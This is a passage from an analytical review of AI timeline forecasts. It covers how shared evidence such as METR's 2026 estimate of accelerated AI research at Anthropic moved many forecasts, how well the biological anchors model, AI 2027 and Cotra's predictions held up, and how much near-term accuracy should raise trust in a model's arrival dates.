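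The three groups also see the same news and read each other's work. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters all saw ChatGPT, and many had probably read about biological anchors. If the new evidence was good, all three groups were right to change their forecasts, but that evidence should count once, not three times. The review warns that there are few independent models, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. It also cites a European policy assessment as independent support, but notes that this assessment reviewed the same evidence.

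The RAND claim is therefore reasonable if it means that forecasts have moved earlier partly because of real measurements. It doesn't support a particular date, since the latest central estimates still differ by 17 years. Those estimates are also for different milestones. The survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave a median of 2116 for full automation of labour.

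### One report behind many forecasts

Forecasters moved together again in November 2026, and this time the shared evidence is easy to identify. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then estimated when an AI would make human AI researchers obsolete, using several methods:

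| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift relative to AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff reports of uplift | mid-2028 |

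The dates span less than a year and a half, but much of the evidence behind them comes from a single company and its employees. Other forecasters also relied on METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called it a strong reason to expect shorter timelines. Cotra (2026) also used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with modelling help from Ryan Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that it moved many people towards earlier dates. Treating these sources as separate confirmations would count METR's report several times.

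Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points to errors that several of these forecasts could share. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, then changed his mind. He says his calculations and Cotra's both assumed that computing power for experiments had stayed on its usual trend. If it had grown at twice that rate, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. Both articles also used informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported how much AI sped up their work, with answers as high as twelvefold in October.

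Forecasts can also share an error about how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two influential forecasts with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from METR's time horizons put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. AI 2027 put it at more than 110 times either figure. The companies' work may be messier than METR's test tasks, but if the comparison is fair, both forecasts are too high and their agreement is poor evidence for either.

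Evidence from a different source is a better check than another extrapolation from Anthropic's figures. Tadepalli uses a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their current AI rather than return to an older model. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates from this that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, compared with the sevenfold figure he had used for Anthropic.

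## How have timeline models' near-term predictions fared?

To find out which forecasts are accurate, we have to compare them with events, not just with each other. For now, the only events available are those before the arrival date, such as growth in computing power, benchmark scores and AI's effect on research. People have checked such predictions in detail for the biological anchors model, Davidson's 2023 successor to it, the AI 2027 scenario and the AI Futures Model. Each had at least one large miss, though the misses weren't all in the same direction. Whether these misses should change a model's weight is a separate question.

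### Biological anchors and its successor

Cotra's 2020 model and Davidson's 2023 model both depend on how fast effective compute grows. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements Epoch AI had since made. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten used that comparison to grade Cotra's model as well.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
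| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 in the first row is the total forecast divided by the forecast for algorithms. The models' large error was in algorithms. Alexander rates both models as close on spending and on the price of computation, and he is impressed that they more or less predicted the huge data centres of recent years. Neither model accounted for training runs getting longer, which probably explains part of the shortfall in computing power.

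To see how much each error matters, we can again assume constant growth and a gap of 12 orders of magnitude between the best system of 2020 and a transformative one.

| Growth rates | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured computing power, forecast algorithms | 18 | 2038 |
| Forecast computing power, measured algorithms | 13 | 2033 |
| Both as measured | 12 | 2032 |

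Correcting the algorithms alone removes most of the error, as Alexander says.

The image-recognition study behind Cotra's estimate found that a 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 system to reach the same accuracy, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that nobody has achieved. But according to Alexander, later research suggests that algorithmic progress is slower on easy tasks, because researchers have already found the easy improvements, and that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between tasks. Using the unadjusted 1.7 would have reduced the wait in the table only from 22 years to 18, so most of the error came from the study's figure rather than Cotra's adjustment.

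### What it took to get 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Epoch AI's numbers replace the original ones. Crox's own account is more complicated because he made two changes to the model. The dates below are for AI that can automate the whole economy.

| Changes to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | around 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
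| Higher estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |
| Both, average of three scenarios | 2030 |

Crox calls the first change uncontroversial. He puts growth in effective compute at 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold in the newer data, figures that differ a little from Alexander's.

The second change is a judgement, which Crox admits is more debatable. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from 2.5% at roughly 10²⁷ operations, Crox put full automation at about 2 × 10³² operations, down from Davidson's 10³⁶. This lowers the requirement by a factor of 5,000, equal to about nine years of growth at the original rate of 2.5-fold a year.

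The three scenarios differ in the present level of automation, the size of the gap and future growth. Their dates range from 2026 to 2035, and the widely repeated date of 2030 is the average of that range. Measured inputs account for only about half of the move from 2040.

### Did the method fail, or one parameter?

Alexander thinks the method mostly worked. In his view, Cotra was right that progress would come from more computation and that researchers could measure it as effective compute, but one badly estimated parameter made the forecast date wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the whole approach was flawed, because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant well before the 2050s. Alexander replies that no such paradigm has appeared, but says Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than the model implied.

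One critic of the retrospective says the new paradigm did appear, in the form of reasoning models, which spend more computation working out an answer before giving it. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, capability kept rising for a reason that Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander accepts that reasoning models changed the trend in time horizons around 2024 but considers the effect small compared with 12 orders of magnitude. Another reader defended Cotra, arguing that reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so developers can't scale it up as far as training.

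Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of the critic's case. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A timeline model can therefore predict training computation correctly and still predict capability growth that is too slow.

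The critic also objects to the anchors themselves. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how much computation a transformative AI needs. The critic argues that averaging can't help when the process that produces the estimates has no connection to the answer, and that an absurdly high anchor cancelling out an absurdly low one is no reason for confidence. Alexander grants that the good result in the middle might have been luck.

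The measurements can't settle this dispute because they test only how much effective compute developers would have in a given year, while the anchors are estimates of how much developers will need. Crox lowered Davidson's requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, which suggests that more than one parameter was wrong, but he based this change on a guess about the abilities of 2024 systems.

### AI 2027 against 2025

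The AI 2027 scenario contains specific numbers, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events keep pace with the scenario and 0.5 if they move half as fast.

For a milestone with a date, the multiplier is the time the scenario allowed divided by the time it took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI got there in October. The scenario allowed two months and OpenAI took six, so the multiplier is about 0.33.

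| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Time horizon for coding at 80% success | on course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of software work at AI companies | rising through 2025 | well behind |
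| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading companies to earn about half as much revenue as those companies did.

Some of these grades depend on what the graders count as the prediction. The graph of time horizons published with AI 2027, which was all readers had to go by in 2025, contained an error and showed a faster rise than a typical run of the model. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a run that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

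The prediction about software work missed partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They later lowered that estimate, and their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original one for the start. They also found no sign of a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

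The scenario's descriptive claims mostly held up. AI agents appeared, struggled to find wide use as personal assistants and became useful to programmers. But the scenario wrongly predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. Descriptive claims are harder to grade than numbers because the grader has to decide what counts as "unreliable in practice" or "widespread".

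### Adding up the grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the predicted quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the details. Counting all 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mainly from computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. If those seven had averaged exactly 1, an average of only 0.53 across the other eight would have given an overall mean of 0.75. The authors preferred to group the predictions because they are most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve, and capability can be measured directly. That reasoning is sensible, but the headline figure still depends on weights chosen after the results were in.

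The predicted dates depend on which estimate of the pace of progress is used. AI 2027 places the whole transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. If progress runs at a constant multiple m of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places t months after April 2025 would instead occur t/m months after April 2025.

| Pace multiplier | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
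|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, and allowing for this moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They later raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%, using data up to July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. A critic had objected that the original 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's speed-up of software work had reached only 17% of the predicted level. A co-author of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

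A more generous outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September and described the scenario as only about a month behind. But a month is a large delay for a scenario that was less than half a year old. If a prediction due five months after publication takes six, its pace multiplier is 0.83, and at that pace a forecast for the start of 2028 would be almost seven months late. Early predictions are also the easiest, since many of them describe products that companies are already developing.

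### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The hardest test of the AI Futures Model came in November 2026, when METR published its report on Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

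The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, which METR suggested could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

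*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. METR was much less confident in its guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so it applies less to messier work.

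METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in a note at the top that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, but he also points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The data from public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

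The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report is close to what METR's numbers give. If overall progress is P times as fast as before and AI caused a share a of the increase, AI's own contribution is

1 + a(P − 1)

With P = 1.9 and a = 0.8, this is 1.72. METR's other estimates lead to very different answers.

| METR's analysis | Overall pace | Speed-up from AI, at an 80% share | Speed-up from AI, at a 50% share |
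|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more below 4%, but a speed-up of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. How far the model missed therefore depends on whether METR's main estimate is about right.

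### How much faster must the researchers be?

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold or twofold requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' work, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report. Training computation and better algorithms both contribute to progress, but AI is assumed to speed up only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the required gain. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must become 4 to 9 times as fast.

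Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Accounting for this brings her estimate to roughly 10, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula. If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, and AI multiplies researchers' labour by L, the overall speed-up is about

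1 + s(√L − 1)

before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's figures imply that s is between one half and two thirds. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was multiplying research labour by 1.7. The formula turns this into an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.20, which is within the range he expected. Greenblatt's two estimates were consistent with each other, so if METR is right about Anthropic, his estimate of labour was probably much too low for that company.

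### Filtering the simulated futures

Lifland and colleagues then used their model to work out what the unexpected result implied. Each run of the AI Futures Model draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a forecaster's distributions, then simulates AI progress to produce a trajectory that gives AI's speed-up of progress in each month and a date for each milestone. The forecasters left the model and its distributions unchanged, but kept only the trajectories in which the speed-up in November 2026 matched 1.7, and read the milestone dates from those.

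The main milestone was the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Its median date in the filtered trajectories was February 2027.

Filtering can move a date so far because it can keep a much larger share of fast trajectories than of slow ones. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 trajectories are fast, 1,600 are medium and 8,000 are slow. If 40% of the fast ones, 2% of the medium ones and 0.1% of the slow ones match the observation, the filter keeps 160 fast trajectories, 32 medium and 8 slow. Fast trajectories go from 4% of the total to 80%, so they largely determine the new median. This is Bayesian updating within a single model, like Davidson's update on the years without AGI.

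The forecasters also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the dates later because it removed trajectories that start lower and rise more steeply. To go from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In a trajectory at only 1.1 in May, that part would have to double every 2.1 months to reach 1.7, and the speed-up would be rising much faster by November.

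February 2027 is earlier than the dates from the simpler extrapolations. In the typical filtered trajectory, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched a median researcher's, which is higher than in the simple extrapolation. In the full model, automation also speeds up progress further after November.

The forecasts had changed greatly since August, when Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave only a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance for June 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman researcher had been around the end of 2028. The forecasters now said only that 2027 was likely, rather than simply adopting the filtered date. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

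Filtering can only choose among futures that the model can produce, which is a serious weakness here. It uses the surprise to update the parameters but keeps the model's structure fixed. If the structure is wrong, the surviving trajectories may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and become inaccurate soon afterwards. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both parameters and structure as explanations for the miss, but their preliminary analysis reached no firm conclusion. The filter also treats 1.7 as a measurement, although METR's own alternatives would support anything from almost no speed-up to 2.5. Requiring 1.3 instead would keep a different set of trajectories, with later dates.

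### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra has also published yearly forecasts based on trends and her own judgement, which makes them a useful comparison with the formal models. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was just under five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this to a median of 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

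Seven weeks later, Cotra considered the forecast far too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of the previous record holder. At the old rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken about eight months. She now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

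The measurement was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few long tasks left that the best models couldn't do. That interval was too wide to rule out that her original forecast was on track. She relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had completed 14 at least once, but only four reliably. She also cited AI agents that had built large, precisely specified programs.

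Cotra's forecasts for 2025, by contrast, had overestimated progress on nearly every capability benchmark. She made them in a survey run by the group Sage, which also determined the outcomes. She underestimated revenue, expecting the leading companies' combined annualised total to reach only about $17 billion, when it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects that part of this miss came from the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion for 2024, since a friend's estimate was $6.4 billion. If the friend was right, revenue grew nearly fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold, which is much closer to her prediction of just under fourfold growth.

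In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. By March she thought 10% was about right, because she could no longer find a solid trend showing it wouldn't happen soon.

### Who grades whom

Most of these grades come from people with a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and the AI Futures Project judged how far METR's report contradicted its own model. Crox discussed his update with Davidson before publishing it. Alexander, who judged the biological anchors model, co-wrote AI 2027. METR, which supplies the time horizons used to grade AI 2027 and Cotra's forecasts, employs Cotra and has a timeline model that competes with the AI Futures Model.

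This doesn't seem to have made the grades flattering. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade of 65% was harsher than the outside reviewer's, and they published a spreadsheet of every prediction so that others could grade them differently. Mowshowitz reports that METR's estimate surprised its own staff, who hadn't expected substantial acceleration. He thinks they should have, because people inside the AI companies had been saying the same thing for months and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier.

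Dependence on one company's data is a bigger problem than self-grading. Anthropic supplied the data behind the November estimate and chose what to redact. It also has a direct interest in how people interpret the estimate, because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress. The threshold is met when progress is roughly twice as fast as its fastest earlier pace and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had.

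## Does near-term accuracy justify more weight on a model's arrival date?

A forecaster can be right about next year for reasons that have no bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. A successful near-term prediction therefore justifies more weight on a model's arrival date only if the modeller made it before the data existed, rival models gave the outcome a different probability, and the prediction tests an assumption that strongly affects the arrival date.

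Forecasters often agree about the short run even when they disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the spring 2026 survey answers of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on earlier questions). The table gives each group's median answers about METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate.

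| Group | Longest time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the time horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The dates in the last column differ by up to nine years, but the forecasts for 2026 are so close that the result will hardly help us choose between the groups. Other predictions differ more between forecasters but don't test anything important to their arrival dates. For example, AI 2027's later dates depend little on OpenAI's valuation, so the miss on valuation is a weak reason to doubt them.

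### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the 19th century about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means building the theory to fit a fact people already knew. William Whewell thought successful predictions carried special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they mostly impress the uninformed, and John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction imaginary. Mill and Keynes judged a theory by how well it fits the facts, regardless of when people learned them.

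The best argument for giving more weight to prediction than to fitting known results is that someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a theory until it fits, and then the fit mainly shows that the theory was adjustable. The philosopher Peter Lipton called this fudging. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made a statistical version of the argument in 2004. A polynomial with ten free coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, including their random errors, and will usually miss the eleventh. Predicting the eleventh point correctly is evidence that the curve follows the trend rather than the errors.

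The usual reply is that timing matters only as a sign of whether the theorist used the data. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein's general relativity explained it. Physicists still count this explanation as strong evidence for the theory, because it had no free parameter Einstein could have adjusted to get the right number. The philosopher John Worrall argues that old data can count fully if the theorist didn't need them to build the theory.

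I think the reply is right in principle, but it offers timeline modellers little help. Their models have many adjustable parameters, and modellers can rarely show that the historical record didn't influence their choices. A forecast with a publication date avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to record such forecasts for benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion.

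Even when predictions are published in advance, people can pick out the successes afterwards. If 20 models each have an independent 5% chance of getting some figure right by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. We therefore have to look at what every model predicted, including the ones that got little attention.

### How far one observation should move the weights

As in Bayesian model averaging, an observation multiplies the ratio of two models' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Suppose two equally weighted models assigned an event probabilities of 4% and 20%, and the event happens. The second model's weight is now five times the first's, having risen from 0.50 to 0.83. If the first model had assigned 18% instead of 4%, the second model's weight would have risen only to 0.53. The second model's forecast is the same in both cases, so the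 difference in its final weight comes from the first model's forecast.

The 4% figure resembles a real case, in which the AI Futures Model had assigned a probability below 4% to the speed-up later inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. A rival model that had assigned it 20% would have gained a lot of weight, even though 20% is also a low probability.

We can also work out in advance how informative a question is. If two equally weighted models assign an event probabilities of 4% and 20%, it has a 12% chance of happening. The weights would move by 0.33 if it happens and by about 0.045 in the other direction if it doesn't. The average movement is 0.12 × 0.33 + 0.88 × 0.045, or 0.08. With equal weights, this average is always half the gap between the two probabilities, so for 18% and 20% it is only 0.01.

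### When the measurement is uncertain

These updates assume that we know whether the event happened. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was uncertain, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. Suppose an investigation reports an event with probability a if it happened and probability b if it didn't. A model that gave the event probability p then gave the report a probability of

ap + b(1 − p)

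The table applies this to the models that gave 4% and 20%.

| Chance of a report if the event happened | Chance of a report if it didn't | Bayes factor | New weight of the 20% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.59 |

If an investigation is wrong one time in ten, the update shrinks by about half. Both models gave the event a low probability, so both gave a fairly high probability to a false report.

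Measurements of time horizons can have large errors. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* cites this interval as a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the data. Suppose two equally weighted models had predicted 4.8 and 2.4 hours, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. An exact measurement of 4.8 hours would raise the first model's weight from 0.5 to 0.88. But METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, so the weight would rise only to 0.62.

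The estimate also depends on how analysts process the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined a technical term in METR's own curve fitting. The term had tended to raise the 50% time horizons of strong AI systems and lower those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster. It had generally lowered the 80% time horizons of all systems.

Estimates at 80% success can differ even more. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results with a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes when success was averaged over all tasks of the same length, because the hardest tasks lower the average. A statistician who works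 with METR replied that a similar model had produced 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. Anyone who wants credit for forecasting this quantity should specify exactly how it is measured.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal increases in time horizon represent equal progress. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some systems, their time horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The overall exponential trend held in their reanalysis, but a timeline model could still have gained or lost credit because the time horizons of a particular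 year's systems were in the 2-to-30-minute range, where increases are easier.

### Which part of the model did the prediction test?

Most timeline models combine a forecast of growing inputs with a guess about how much input is enough. In the biological anchors model, the input is effective compute, and the guess is how much of it a transformative system requires. A correct compute forecast supports only the forecast of inputs, but when we give weights to whole models, we can easily count it as support for the guess too.

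Suppose model A predicts that effective compute will grow by one order of magnitude a year and that arrival requires 8 more orders of magnitude, which puts arrival 8 years away. Model B predicts growth of half an order of magnitude a year and a requirement of 16 more orders of magnitude, which puts arrival 32 years away. Growth then turns out to be fast, which was nine times as likely under model A as under model B. If the models started with equal weights, model A now has a weight of 0.90.

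Data on growth are not evidence about the requirement. If both requirements were equally plausible before we saw the data, and had no connection with the growth rate, they remain equally plausible afterward. We should therefore update the growth rates and then combine them with each requirement.

| Growth | Requirement | Years to arrival | Probability, weighting whole models | Probability, weighting the parts |
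|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 orders of magnitude | 8 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Fast | 16 orders of magnitude | 16 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Slow | 8 orders of magnitude | 16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 16 orders of magnitude | 32 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Weighting whole models treats A and B as the only possible combinations, so it gives a 90% chance of arrival within 8 years, twice what the evidence supports.

Forecasts based on time horizon work the same way. Correctly predicting the trend supports a modeller's account of the trend, but not the assumption that a one-year time horizon is enough for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project cut that requirement from three years to one, and no near-term measurement of time horizon could have shown which figure was right.

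Near-term accuracy could still justify more weight on the arrival date in two ways. First, the reason for expecting fast growth might also be a reason to expect a low requirement, in which case the two parts are not independent. Second, the modeller might have good judgement, so that being right about growth makes their other guesses more trustworthy. People have tested a version of this second idea.

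### Do accurate forecasters have different long-range views?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The organisers could then check whether the most accurate forecasters on these questions differed from the others in their views of the risks up to 2100.

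The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasters, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

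The AI questions produced some of the biggest surprises. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
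| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these four results were independent, they would multiply to a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts. But they all reflect faster AI progress than people expected, so the real evidence is much weaker. The experts did worse on some other questions. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Someone weighting AI forecasts has reason to count the AI questions more, but should decide that before seeing which group did better on them.

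The tournament is the most direct evidence on whether near-term accuracy carries over, but it examined people's risk estimates rather than models' arrival dates. Someone can expect AGI soon and still expect it to be safe. The tournament could also have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and risk estimates. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes any real correlation look smaller.

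A later survey compares accuracy with arrival dates more directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, about half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted 2025's AI developments slightly more accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, the survey included few people with very long timelines.

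The same analysis explains why benchmark forecasts may not separate the two camps even in a larger sample. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect fast progress but think high scores mean little for real work. High scores are therefore evidence against only the first group's view. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades on grounds like the second group's.

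### Forecasts over 25 years

Very few studies cover enough time to compare short-range and long-range forecasts of the same thing. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which national borders would change.

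Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Accuracy declined with time on both topics, but faster for border changes, where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts either. This is some evidence that short-range skill carries over to longer ranges. It suggests we should expect more from long-range forecasts in fields where knowledge demonstrably improves short-range ones.

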